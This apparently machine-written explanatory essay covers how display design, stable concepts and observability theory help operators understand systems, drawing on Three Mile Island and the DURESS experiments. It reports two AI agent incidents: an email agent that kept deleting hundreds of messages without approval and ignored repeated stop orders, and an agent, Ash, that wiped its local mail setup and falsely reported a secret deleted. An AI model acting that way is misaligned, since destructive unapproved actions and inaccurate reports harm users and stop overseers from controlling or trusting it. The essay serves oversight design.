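# How complex systems can be made understandable and controllable for their human operators

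## What it means for an operator to understand a system

Operators of power plants, autopilots, web services and AI agents see only part of the systems they run. From that part they have to work out what the system is doing, what it will do next and how to change it. Several fields study how design can make this easier, including human factors (the study of how people work with machines), control theory and software engineering. The newest of these systems, AI agents, are language models that work in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with a software tool and reading the result before choosing the next.

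### An agent in an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, set an agent to work on her email. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts, files and messaging apps. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit within what the model can process, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting mail. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening Yue sent it one question and three orders to stop from her phone. It kept executing commands, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

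The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary. In 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, Yue calls it a "rookie mistake". She may be judging herself too harshly, because her screenshot of the exchange shows one command after another and no notice that the agent had lost the instruction.

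To run this agent safely, its operator has to know:

- which accounts it can reach, and whether "delete" moves a message to the trash or erases it;
- whether the instruction to ask first is still in force;
- what it is doing now, and which messages it will touch next;
- what it has already deleted, and how to get that back;
- which command stops it, and from where.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for agents in general. A user needs to know what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it has had and whether it has reached the goal. In an invented example close to Yue's case, a storage agent deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including important project documents, without consulting the owner. The list has no separate item for whether a standing instruction still holds.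 The paper treats that as a matter of verification, because stating a preference achieves little if the agent misreads or ignores it and the user cannot check.

### State, display and the operator's model

The operator is the person responsible for running a system, whether or not they built it. Yue was her agent's operator, although other people wrote OpenClaw and trained the model.

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it will do next. OpenClaw stores an agent's standing instructions and memories in text files that the agent can edit. The state of an email agent running on OpenClaw includes the mailbox, the current wording of those files, any scheduled jobs and whatever part of the conversation is still in the model's context.

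The display is whatever the system shows the operator, from a warning light to a chat message. It can disagree with the system's state. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher gave an agent named Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then pressed it to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after she had confirmed the request twice, it wiped its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because wiping the local setup had changed nothing on the provider's server. The study was meant to show that such failures happen and does not estimate how often.

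A transition is a change from one state to another. The operator can cause it (Yue tells the agent to start), the surroundings can cause it (a new email arrives), or the system can cause it by itself. The system starts compaction by itself, which is part of why it surprised Yue. She had done nothing at that moment to make her expect a change.

The operator's model is the simplified account of the system that the operator uses to predict what it will do. It has to be simplified because nobody can hold the full state of even a modest computer program in mind. How much it can leave out depends on what the operator is trying to achieve and what they must prevent. An operator who only wants a list of old newsletters can ignore compaction. But if they have given the agent power to delete, they need to know that compaction can change whether it is still waiting for approval, because the two states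 call for opposite responses.

Whether an operator understands a system depends on the task. They understand it when their mental model and the display together let them do three things well enough for the task: tell what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and choose the command that changes it. By this standard, Yue had no reason to doubt that she understood her agent on the test inbox, but she did not understand it on the real one.

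### Norman's two gaps

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes how an operator's understanding of a system can break down. People have goals in their own terms, while a machine's controls and readings are in physical terms. This mismatch creates two gaps: the gulf of execution, between what a person wants and the commands available, and the gulf of evaluation, between what the system shows and what the person needs to know.

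Norman's refrigerator had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, and two controls labelled as if each governed one of them. In fact, moving either control changed both temperatures. To make the freezer colder without changing the fresh-food temperature, an owner had to find the right combination of settings without knowing how each control affected the two compartments. Each trial took 24 hours to settle, by which time the owner might have forgotten the last setting. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had a single thermostat and a single cooling unit, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. He thought a label explaining this would probably have made the refrigerator workable by correcting the owner's mental model, with no change to the machinery.

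Norman described seven stages in crossing the gulfs. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, plans a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives the new state of the system, interprets it and compares it with the goal. He called the stages an approximation and noted that people skip and reorder them. Most operators of automated systems spend their time monitoring a process that is already running, and they often start by perceiving its state. They notice a drifting reading or an alarm, diagnose the cause, and only then set a goal. Yue, for example, saw commands she did not expect, asked what was going on, and a minute later was trying to stop them.

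Of her two gaps, the one in execution was wider. She could read the commands well enough to see that something was wrong, since one carried a comment about trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, but the display did not show her the cause. She knew exactly what she wanted, but her phone let her send only chat messages, and those did not stop the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that to intervene, a person needs both enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to take it.

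A display can also contain the right information in the wrong form. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If the meter shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it, remember earlier readings and work out the rate in their head. A display of the rate removes that work. Designers can reduce an operator's effort in this way, or operators can reduce it themselves through practice, and an observer can't easily tell which has happened. The paper quotes an expert user of a text editor who thinks "delete that word" and finds that his fingers have already typed the two-letter command. A beginner would still have to learn that arbitrary command, so an expert's ease is weak evidence that a display is good.

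Norman also explained that users never see the designer's model of the system, so they build their own from what he called the system image, which includes the controls, displays, messages and any manuals they read. Yue's model came largely from a test inbox too small to trigger compaction. It correctly predicted what the agent would do there, but the test could not have shown her where the model would fail.

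*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the second gap for AI agents. Its 4,799 questions cover facts about the state of the work, extracted from agents' complete records of 37 programming tasks. A language model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly from the complete records, but only 52.0% from the reports alone that the agents had written for their users. When asked directly, the agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly. Users could therefore have obtained most of the missing information if they had known what to ask, but the reports often gave them no reason to ask.

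Because the readers were models, these figures are a better measure of what the reports contain than of what a person would learn from them. Many of the facts would not interest a supervisor, but the difference was still 36.1 points on a sample of questions that two other models both judged relevant to supervision. Two human annotators estimated that more than half of the missing information concerned things that the reports mentioned, but in too little detail to answer a question about them, as would be the case with "Cleaned up the inbox."

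### Explanation, interpretability and audit

People often confuse an operator's understanding with three other things, each of which a system can have while its operator is lost.

One is the explanation of a single output. It shows which parts of the input most influenced a model's answer. An email agent could explain each deletion it proposes, for example by noting that the message is a two-year-old newsletter that was never opened. This helps the operator judge the proposal, and Gaube and colleagues list explainability among the things that effective oversight may require. But Yue could have read a correct explanation for each of several hundred deletions without learning that the agent had stopped waiting for her approval, because none would have covered the missing rule that should have governed all of them.

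Researchers in neural-network interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network, finding which patterns of internal activity correspond to which concepts and how the network computes with them. Nothing in Yue's account points to a fault at that level. By her account, the agent lost the instruction during compaction. A perfect theory of the network would have explained why it then deleted mail, but she would still have needed to know that the instruction was missing, what had happened to her mailbox and how to stop the program. Knowledge of a machine's internals can also be unnecessary, as the owner of Norman's refrigerator could have managed well without knowing anything about refrigerants. Interpretability research may well give operators useful instruments, such as a warning when internal activity follows a suspicious pattern. The warning would be part of the display, and its usefulness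 would depend on whether the operator could act on it. The same applies to monitorability, the extent to which a model's written reasoning lets an observer predict or catch what it does.

Auditability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, usually from logs. Yue had something close to a live log on her phone during the deletions, but logs mostly serve other people, who have more time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, as when a developer watches for declining accuracy over many patients, and from compliance oversight, as when a hospital official orders retraining. An operator works in real time. A full log may also be hard to read quickly. When Xu and colleagues gave their model reader everything that had appeared in the agent's terminal window, about four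 times as much text as the reports, it still missed about a quarter of the answers.

Complete logs can also be insufficient for an auditor. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) compares them to the knotted cords of the Inca, which survive although the practice of reading them has decayed. The paper argues that an institution may keep every prompt, tool call and approval and still be unable to tell which of them belonged to one action. A later reader has to be able to recover who made the request, under what authority, what evidence the system had, which version ran and what resulted, without relying on the memory of those who were present. The paper offers no data, but the email agent illustrates the problem. A log could contain every deletion command, but an auditor could not tell which deletions the owner had approved unless the log tied each command to the instruction in force at the time.

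An operator might still do quite well without any of the three: explanations of individual choices, a view into the network, or an archive. A plain screen for the same agent could show the line "ask before deleting: on", counts of messages proposed for deletion and messages deleted, and a pause button that works from a phone. That would cover most of what Yue lacked, as long as the line about asking first matches what the agent will actually do.

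### Four properties

That imagined screen depends on properties of the system behind it as much as on its layout. Four of them matter most for legibility, the degree to which the people responsible for a system can read what it is doing and why from what it shows them:

- Stable primitives: the units in which the operator thinks and gives commands, such as a valve, a file or "archive", keep their meaning from one use to the next.
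- Observable state: the operator can work out the parts of the state that matter to the task from what the system displays over time.
- Defined transitions: definite rules, which the operator can learn, fix what follows from each event in each state.
- Causal feedback: the operator finds out what an action changed, soon enough and clearly enough to learn from it.

These four properties come from fields that developed them for their own purposes, not from an established standard list. Observability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by measuring them. Rules for transitions come from formal methods, which specify and check systems mathematically. The concern with feedback comes mostly from human factors, and the concern with stable units mostly from software design. Other divisions are possible, and Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges in communication between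 people and agents. Some of these, such as how an agent should interpret a vague goal, fall largely outside the four properties. The properties also do not correspond neatly to Norman's gaps. For instance, an operator who does not know what "delete" does will have trouble both giving the command and understanding a report that the agent has carried it out.

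## Stable primitives, the units an operator thinks in

Nobody can run a system by thinking about every electron or line of code in it. A primitive, such as a valve, a file or a message, spares the operator that detail. It is stable if it passes three tests:

- The operator can name it, and so can refer to it in a command or in a question to a colleague.
- It keeps its identity over time. A message that an agent proposed to archive this morning is still recognisably that message in the afternoon, even if it has moved to another folder.
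- It behaves the same wherever it appears. "Delete" does not move a message to the trash in one window and erase it in another.

A unit can behave consistently for years and then stop. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators judged how much cooling water the reactor's main loop held from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop. As Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) explain in *Ecological Interface Design*, this worked as long as the loop was in its usual condition. Once the water began to boil and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer showed how much water there was. The operators did not know this, so they kept relying on the level and concluded that the loop held plenty of water when it held a great deal of steam.

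### Jackson's concepts

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, has defined such units exactly for software, and he calls them concepts. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) describes a concept as a unit of functionality that users deal with directly, with a purpose, a visible state and a set of actions. A social media app might include the concepts Post, Comment, Friend, Upvote and Password. Each is a small state machine, so its definition lists the states it can be in and how each action changes them.

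Upvote lets users vote on items. Its actions are upvote, downvote and unvote, and each applies to one user and one item. Its state is the record of who has voted on what, and in which direction. In a simple version, this record is a function *v* that gives some pairs of a user *u* and an item *i* the value +1 or −1 and leaves all other pairs blank:

- upvote(*u*, *i*) sets *v*(*u*, *i*) to +1;
- downvote(*u*, *i*) sets it to −1;
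- unvote(*u*, *i*) makes it blank again.

An item's score is the sum of its values over all users. Each pair of user and item has at most one value, so nobody can vote twice on the same item. An app that stored only a running total for each post could not prevent double voting, so the concept has to cover users and items together.

The Password concept has three actions, which set a user's password, check an entered password, and test whether a proposed password meets the requirements. Meng and Jackson sum up the concept with a scenario in which a user sets the password "secret", and then a check with "secret" succeeds and a check with "wrong" fails. The software stores only a scrambled form of each password and the random value it mixed in before scrambling. A programmer has to get those details right, but an operator can ignore them and still predict correctly who will get in.

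Programmers have traditionally put everything about a user into one unit, including the login name, password, display name and email address. Jackson's approach divides these among separate concepts, so changing a display name doesn't affect how a person logs in. The concepts are also reusable. Comment, for example, is defined to work on anything, whether a post, a product in a shop or a newspaper article, so users who have learned it in one app already understand most of it in the next. But a familiar name can mislead them when software uses it for something else, as when the agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret after wiping only its local mail setup.

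People can learn concepts one at a time because no concept calls another or depends on another's state. Microservices, the small programs that make up many web services, may instead call and query one another until their connections are hard to follow. Separate rules, which Meng and Jackson call synchronizations, connect the concepts.

The benefit of this independence shows in the history of the app, the sequence of actions that have taken place in it. Suppose that Ana's history is:

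set password, check password, upvote, check password, unvote.

Removing the Upvote actions leaves "set, check, check", which Password could have produced alone, and removing the Password actions leaves "upvote, unvote", which Upvote could have produced alone. Every history of an app interleaves histories of its concepts in this way. If *t* is a history of the whole app, and *t*|*C* is what remains after removing every action that does not belong to concept *C*, then *C* permits *t*|*C* by itself. So whatever holds in every history of Password alone, such as that a check never succeeds with the wrong password, also holds in an app with fifty other concepts. A user who understands Password does not have to revise that understanding when the developers add Upvote.

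### Choosing the level

A unit can pass all three tests and still be nearly useless. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) ask the reader to imagine tying a pair of shoes by typing commands to two robotic arms. The only display is 15 meters, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Every meter has a name, remains the same meter and always measures the same thing, but an operator would find it very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped. The example caricatures control rooms where every sensor has its own dial and operators have to work out in their heads what the dials mean together.

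Larger units have the opposite problem. "Tidy the inbox" is close to what the owner wants, but an owner who thinks only at that level cannot tell which messages will be removed. An operator needs units at several levels and a way to move between them.

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, developed a scheme for this called the abstraction hierarchy. It grew out of research on the safety of nuclear plants that began in the 1960s. He and his colleagues reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated. A display built around a list of expected faults would not have helped much in those situations. The hierarchy instead describes how the system is meant to work, at levels running from its purpose down to its physical form. For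 industrial processes there are usually five. Vicente and Rasmussen worked them out for DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs:

| Level | What it covers | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Water at 40 °C in one reservoir and 20 °C in the other, with enough in each to meet demand |
| Abstract function | The underlying flows of mass, energy, information or value | The balance of water and the balance of heat in each reservoir |
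| Generalised function | The standard functions that produce those flows | Supplying, storing and removing water; heating and cooling |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Six valves, two pumps and two heaters |
| Physical form | The appearance and location of the components | The layout of the pipes and equipment |

All five levels describe the same plant. For anything described at one level, the level above gives its purpose and the level below gives the means of achieving it. For example, the heater is there to supply heat, which the plant needs to keep the water at 40 °C. These links make faults quicker to find. Someone repairing a television can first establish that the power supply has failed and then examine only the components that serve it. A hierarchy based on regions of the circuit board would not narrow the search in the same way, because a region may contain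 parts unrelated to power.

The upper levels also contain relationships that no single component reveals. Two of them matter most in DURESS. The volume *V* of water in a reservoir changes according to

ρ d*V*/d*t* = *W*<sub>in</sub> − *W*<sub>out</sub>,

where ρ is the density of water and the two *W* terms are the rates at which mass flows in and out. The temperature is

*T* = *E* / (ρ*cV*),

where *E* is the heat energy in the reservoir and *c* is the specific heat of water. Since *V* appears in both equations, an operator who opens a valve to raise the water level may also change the temperature without meaning to. The reservoirs affect each other as well, because either stream can feed either reservoir. This is useful when a pump fails, but it also means that adjusting the supply to one reservoir can disturb the other.

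A fault breaks at least one of the relationships between quantities that hold when a plant is working normally. If a reservoir leaks, for example, its volume falls faster than it should given the measured flows. An operator can notice this only if the display includes all the quantities in the relationship. Nobody knows beforehand which relationship will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen argue that a display should show all the relationships that matter to the system's goals.

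Their method for designing such displays, ecological interface design, has three principles. Operators should be able to act directly on what they see, for example by dragging a valve's marker to a new setting. Each visual cue should correspond consistently to one of the relationships that govern the process. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island did not meet this requirement. Finally, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so operators do not have to keep it in their heads.

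For DURESS, this means drawing the equations as shapes. The inflow bar sits above the outflow bar, and a line joins their ends. If the outflow bar is longer, the line slants, showing the operator that the volume should be falling. A second slanted line represents the conversion of energy into temperature, and its slope depends on the volume. When the temperature drifts, the operator looks at this line first. If its slope has changed, the cause is in the water balance. Otherwise, it is in the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the input or the output has changed, and then whether the heater or the incoming water is responsible.

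An operator using this display can read the plant at any level but can act on it only through individual valves, pumps and heaters. Vicente and Rasmussen considered adding higher-level commands, such as one for temperature. An automatic controller would have to translate each command into component settings without letting a change to one function affect another. They thought this would be difficult in plants whose functions share equipment. Norman's refrigerator shows what can go wrong, since its two controls were named after functions but the machinery linked them.

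Ecological interface design also depends on designers knowing the relationships that govern a system, and on sensors that can measure the quantities in them. In a water plant, physics supplies most of these relationships. An inbox has fewer, but one that would have been useful to Summer Yue is that every message received should be in the inbox, the archive or the trash, or permanently erased. A display of those four counts would let an owner see at a glance that messages were moving and where they were going.

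### The DURESS experiments

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, compared two displays of DURESS. The physical display showed the component settings and the variables the operator was supposed to control. The other display followed the ecological principles and added the functional information from the higher levels. Some participants were experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow, and others were novices.

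*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) examines whether a recall task can measure the quality of a display. The task comes from research on chess, where stronger players remember positions better. Participants watched a plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time as it ran normally, had a fault, or behaved at random, in ways that broke the laws of physics. After each trial they diagnosed what had happened and recalled the final value of each variable. To make the events as unfamiliar as possible, Vicente gave them no training in diagnosis, no feedback and no list of possible faults.

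The ecological display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the experts. Participants who remembered the functional variables well also tended to diagnose well, but memory for the physical variables was not significantly related to diagnosis. The ecological display also improved memory for the functional variables when the plant obeyed physical laws. Part of that improvement is to be expected, because the physical display did not show those variables. The random trials are stronger evidence that participants used the physical relationships and not just the picture. These trials looked the same on the screen as the others, but participants remembered them significantly worse.

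Participants in this experiment watched the plant but did not operate it, and mostly those who already knew the theory benefited. With enough practice, operators might also learn to do equally well with the plainer display. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* tested the displays over six months. Its participants ran DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant, in real time. One group used an ecological display and the other used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, tuned and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. At the end, the groups swapped displays.

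Overall, the ecological display helped its users detect and recover from faults faster and diagnose them more accurately. Earlier research at Risø had suggested that experienced operators can often compensate for a poor display as long as nothing unusual happens. A trial without faults, such as Yue's test inbox, can therefore make a poor display look good.

Individuals differed substantially in the six-month study. To find out why, Torenvliet and colleagues (2000), in *Making the most of ecological interface design*, compared several possible predictors of performance on a simulated process, including demographic data, the type of instruction and two tests of cognitive style. People did best if they used an ecological display and also scored high on a "holist" style of thinking, which the researchers link to an ability to reason about relationships. This combination was the strongest and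 most consistent predictor. They suggest taking this into account when choosing operators, but the finding is harder for designers to use because the people who run a system are often not chosen for how they think.

Ecological and conventional displays differ in both what they show and how they show it, so simply comparing them cannot reveal which difference matters. In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente examined functional information and graphics in two more tightly controlled experiments, again with a simulated heating and water process. The graphics were shapes whose overall form conveys information, like the slanted lines in DURESS. Experienced participants who saw functional information in this form came to rely on perception to control the plant.

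These results are good evidence that showing several levels helps people handle faults in a small physical process. They are weaker evidence about anything else, because the experiments used closely related simulations. Vicente, who helped devise the method, also conducted much of the research. Designers have since applied the approach in other safety-critical fields, and *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports several usability concerns and misconceptions there.

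### From parts to the whole

Even when the units are well chosen, people can understand every part of a system without understanding the system. A transistor, for example, is simple. In the usual kind, a voltage at one terminal allows current to flow between two others. A diligent student can learn how transistors form a processor, how the processor runs a program, and how to write a program that trains a neural network. The student then understands all the pieces and how they connect, but still does not know what is happening inside the trained network.

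People disagree about whether they could oversee an advanced AI system by dividing its work into pieces small enough to check. Sceptics argue that the more pieces there are, the harder it is to understand the whole from them. For example, a reviewer could inspect every logic gate in a computer running a malicious program and find each one working properly. Defenders reply that engineers often build understandable wholes from understandable parts, such as chip factories and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The sceptics doubt that anybody understands even these well enough to guarantee what they will do.

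Jackson's account of concepts helps show where each side is right. A property of a single concept survives when designers combine that concept with others, but a property that spans several concepts may not. Meng and Jackson give the example of a rule that only the author of a post may delete it. The Password concept can reject every wrong password, and the Post concept can remove exactly the post named in each command. But if nothing in the app requires a successful password check before a deletion, a stranger can delete Ana's post. Each concept's own history is still correct, so studying either one alone would not reveal the mistake, which is in how the designers connected them.

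Transistors fit the same pattern, since each one in a computer keeps following its own simple rule, but what the program does depends on billions of them at once. Understandable parts are worth having because the operator then only has to learn how they affect one another to understand the whole. A person might read all the rules in an app with a few dozen concepts and explicit rules between them, but a trained neural network has no such list of rules.

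The guarantee for single concepts also covers only what a concept can do, not what triggers it. Meng and Jackson describe an app in which, when a moderator rejects a post, the app deletes the post, then deletes all its comments and notifies the people who wrote them. Someone who fully understood the Comment concept could still be surprised to find their comment gone.

Vicente and Rasmussen report that when a display does not show how subsystems depend on each other, people tend to treat them as independent, especially if they are far apart. The DURESS display counters this by drawing the connections, such as the link between volume and temperature. A display for an AI agent would need to do something similar, because the property that matters can span many of the commands the agent sends to its tools, as Yue's rule about asking first did, even when each command is clear on its own.

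## Observable state, or working out what the system is doing

Even operators who understand valves have to find out whether a particular valve is open. Some important quantities, such as the heat stored in a tank, may have no sensor. Operators work these out by combining the readings they have with what they know about how the system behaves.

### Kalman's test

Control theory has an exact account of when this is possible. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, introduced it around 1960 for linear systems, in which every quantity changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the system's quantities and inputs. The model has two equations:

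d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx*

The state *x* is a list of *n* numbers, *u* is the list of inputs (such as the operator's commands), and *y* is the list of readings on the display. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the inputs change it, and *C* how the readings depend on it. The state is observable if the readings over some period determine what the state was at the start. The model then gives the state at every later moment. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) adds that the observer must know the inputs and the model. It also explains that a few sensors can be enough because the parts of a system affect one another, so a reading from one carries information about its neighbours.

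Suppose that nobody touches the controls. The readings at one moment give *Cx*, which is usually too few equations to find *n* unknowns. But the readings are changing at the rate *CAx*, that rate is itself changing at the rate *CA*²*x*, and so on. Each of these gives more equations in the same unknowns. Kalman's test stacks the matrices,

*O* = [*C*; *CA*; *CA*²; … ; *CA*<sup>*n*−1</sup>],

and counts the independent rows, meaning rows that are not weighted sums of one another. This count is the rank of *O*, and the state is observable exactly when the rank is *n*. Further derivatives cannot help, because they only produce weighted sums of rows already in the stack. If the operator does use the controls, the inputs add known amounts to the derivatives, and the observer can subtract them.

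When the rank is less than *n*, at least two different states produce the same readings forever, so an operator cannot tell them apart from the readings.

### Only what the task needs

That may not matter, because few operators need the whole state. Suppose the task depends only on certain combinations of the state variables, *z* = *Lx*. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives the condition for recovering them:

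rank [*O*; *L*] = rank *O*.

Adding the task's rows, *L*, to the stack *O* must not raise its rank. If the rank stays the same, each row of *L* is a weighted sum of the rows of *O*, and the same weighted sum of the readings and their derivatives gives the operator the value they need. If the rank rises, some states look identical on the display but differ in something the task depends on.

Engineers call this property functional observability. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) shows that it is necessary and sufficient for recovering a chosen part of the state. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) extends it to nonlinear systems, where the guarantee holds only near a given starting state.

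### A robot with four possible readings

*Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) uses a condition of this kind to decide what a display should contain. Under this condition, the operator should be able to work out the quantities that matter to the task and how they are changing.

Their example is a robot that moves along a straight line and carries a camera that turns independently. The robot's state consists of its position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. The controls set the camera's turning rate and the robot's jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The operator must keep the velocity above a minimum, and the designer can display any combination of the four state variables.

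To find out how much a reading reveals, Vinod and colleagues differentiate it until the controls enter. The derivative of position is velocity, and the derivative of velocity is acceleration. The next derivative is jerk, which the controls set, so the chain ends there. In symbols, the row for position is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by *A* gives (0, 1, 0, 0), then (0, 0, 1, 0), then only zeros. A position display therefore reveals three dimensions of the state. The paper calls this number the user information index. A display is sufficient for the task if adding a velocity reading would leave its index unchanged:

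| Display | What the operator can work out | Index | Index with velocity added | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, acceleration | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Velocity | Velocity, acceleration | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Heading | Heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Acceleration and heading | Acceleration, heading | 2 | 3 | No |

The acceleration display fails because it reads zero both when a robot is standing still and when it is moving steadily at any speed. To work out the velocity, the operator would have to add up the acceleration over time from a known starting velocity, which the display does not provide. If two robots start at 1 and 3 metres per second and accelerate in the same way, their displays will always match. If their task requires at least 2 metres per second, one may be failing while the other succeeds.

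A high index is not enough. Acceleration and heading together have the same index as velocity but reveal the wrong two dimensions.

Of the 15 possible displays, 12 are sufficient. The method selects the smallest, which here is either position alone or velocity alone, and doesn't rank one above the other. A person would surely prefer the velocity display because they can read it directly.

Vinod and colleagues also account for the operator's trust in the automation. They reason that operators leave to the automation whatever they cannot work out themselves, and that an operator who distrusts it should have to leave less to it. They therefore require the index to reach a minimum, which rises as trust falls. If the minimum is 3, the velocity display no longer qualifies, but position alone still does. If it is 4, the operator needs both position and heading, although heading has nothing to do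 with the robot's speed.

The minimum could come from a questionnaire in which operators rate their trust from 0 to 100%. The paper concentrates on operators who trust too little. The rule would give the least information to operators who trust a faulty machine too much, even though they need it most, but they would still get at least as much as the task requires.

### A power grid

With four candidate readings, a designer can check every combination by hand. Vinod and colleagues also applied the method to the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test model of a power grid, where the candidate readings from 54 generators allow about 18 quadrillion combinations. Their algorithm narrows the search by first setting aside readings with no information relevant to the task. When low trust requires a higher index, it adds readings one at a time, choosing whichever raises the index most.

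The state had 108 variables: the phase of each generator, which is its position in the alternating-current cycle, and the rate at which that phase was changing. The operator's task was to maintain the flow of power to one point in the grid, and this depended on the phases of 17 generators. The method chose displays with these numbers of readings:

| Operator's trust | Normal operation | Every other generator down |
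|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 15 |
| Moderate | 22 | 17 |
| None | 54 | 28 |

In normal operation, the operator can work out only a generator's own phase and rate of change from its reading, because the power input at the generator enters the next derivative. The operator therefore needs all 17 readings. When half of the inputs are removed, the chains of derivatives extend to neighbouring generators, and the operator can in principle infer two of the 17 phases from the other 15. This result took about 27 hours of computing to find. The two lower figures in the right-hand column come from the one-at-a-time search, so smaller displays may exist.

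### The light at Three Mile Island

These calculations assume that each reading depends on the state in the way the designer thinks it does. That assumption was wrong for one important reading at Three Mile Island. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose. A relief valve above the pressurizer opened, as it should have. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, so the control system cut the power that had opened it. A light on the control panel showed that the power had been cut. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open.

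The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of the loop's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line that the operators were using. The operators had wrongly concluded from the pressurizer level that the loop was too full, so they had also cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the official inquiry, the stuck valve would not have damaged the reactor core if they had left that flow alone.

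The light showed the commanded state of the valve, but the operators needed its actual state. While the valve works properly, the two are the same, and the light is as good as a position sensor. Once the valve sticks, its position becomes a separate part of the state, and the light does not depend on it. The light then looks the same whether the valve is closed or stuck open, however long the operators watch, so the light by itself fails Kalman's test. The light had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

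Other readings did depend on the valve's position:

- The pipe leading from the valve reached 285 °F, and one emergency procedure gave 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open.
- Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building.
- The temperature and pressure in the building rose quickly.
- The pressure in the cooling loop fell.

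A perfect observer could probably have worked out from these that the valve was open, but the operators had reasons not to. A small leak had kept the pipe at close to 200 °F for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, told the inquiry that he attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and operators can miss even plainly displayed information. The inquiry also found that the operators did not heed the other signs because they relied on the light. In that respect, the light may have been worse than no light, which would have left them unsure whether the valve had closed.

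To the operators, the leak was an unknown input, so Kalman's theory no longer guaranteed that they could recover the state. Darouach analyses this situation using an example with three state variables and two readings. Without disturbances, an observer can work out all three variables from the two readings. But a particular unknown disturbance, which also affects one of the readings, can hold both readings at zero while none of the variables is zero. An observer who did not know about the disturbance would conclude that the system was at rest. The observer could still recover the differences between the variables, because any motion hidden this way is the same in all three. Designers can use calculations like this to find out in advance which quantities an unexpected leak or fault could hide.

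After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the positions of their relief and safety valves in the control room, as set out in *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and rejects a "command to close" signal as a substitute. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors that detect the noise of steam passing through a valve. These sensors come closer to showing what the operators most needed to know, whether coolant was escaping, because a valve can be almost closed and still leak.

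Software can also show the operator what command was given when they need to know its result, as when the agent Ash reported a deletion that had not happened. The line "ask before deleting: on" would have the same defect if it showed only the setting the owner last chose, and not the one in effect. Hidden state of this kind is common in AI agents.

### An operator who cannot do the mathematics

The main objection to applying control theory to displays is that it assumes the operator knows *A*, *B* and *C* and can calculate perfectly with them. Vinod and colleagues explicitly assume that a user can work out the derivatives of every reading and any weighted sum of them. In the grid with half of its generators down, the user would have to derive 52 quantities from 15 readings. The study did not test its displays on people, and it is hard to believe that anybody could use this one as intended.

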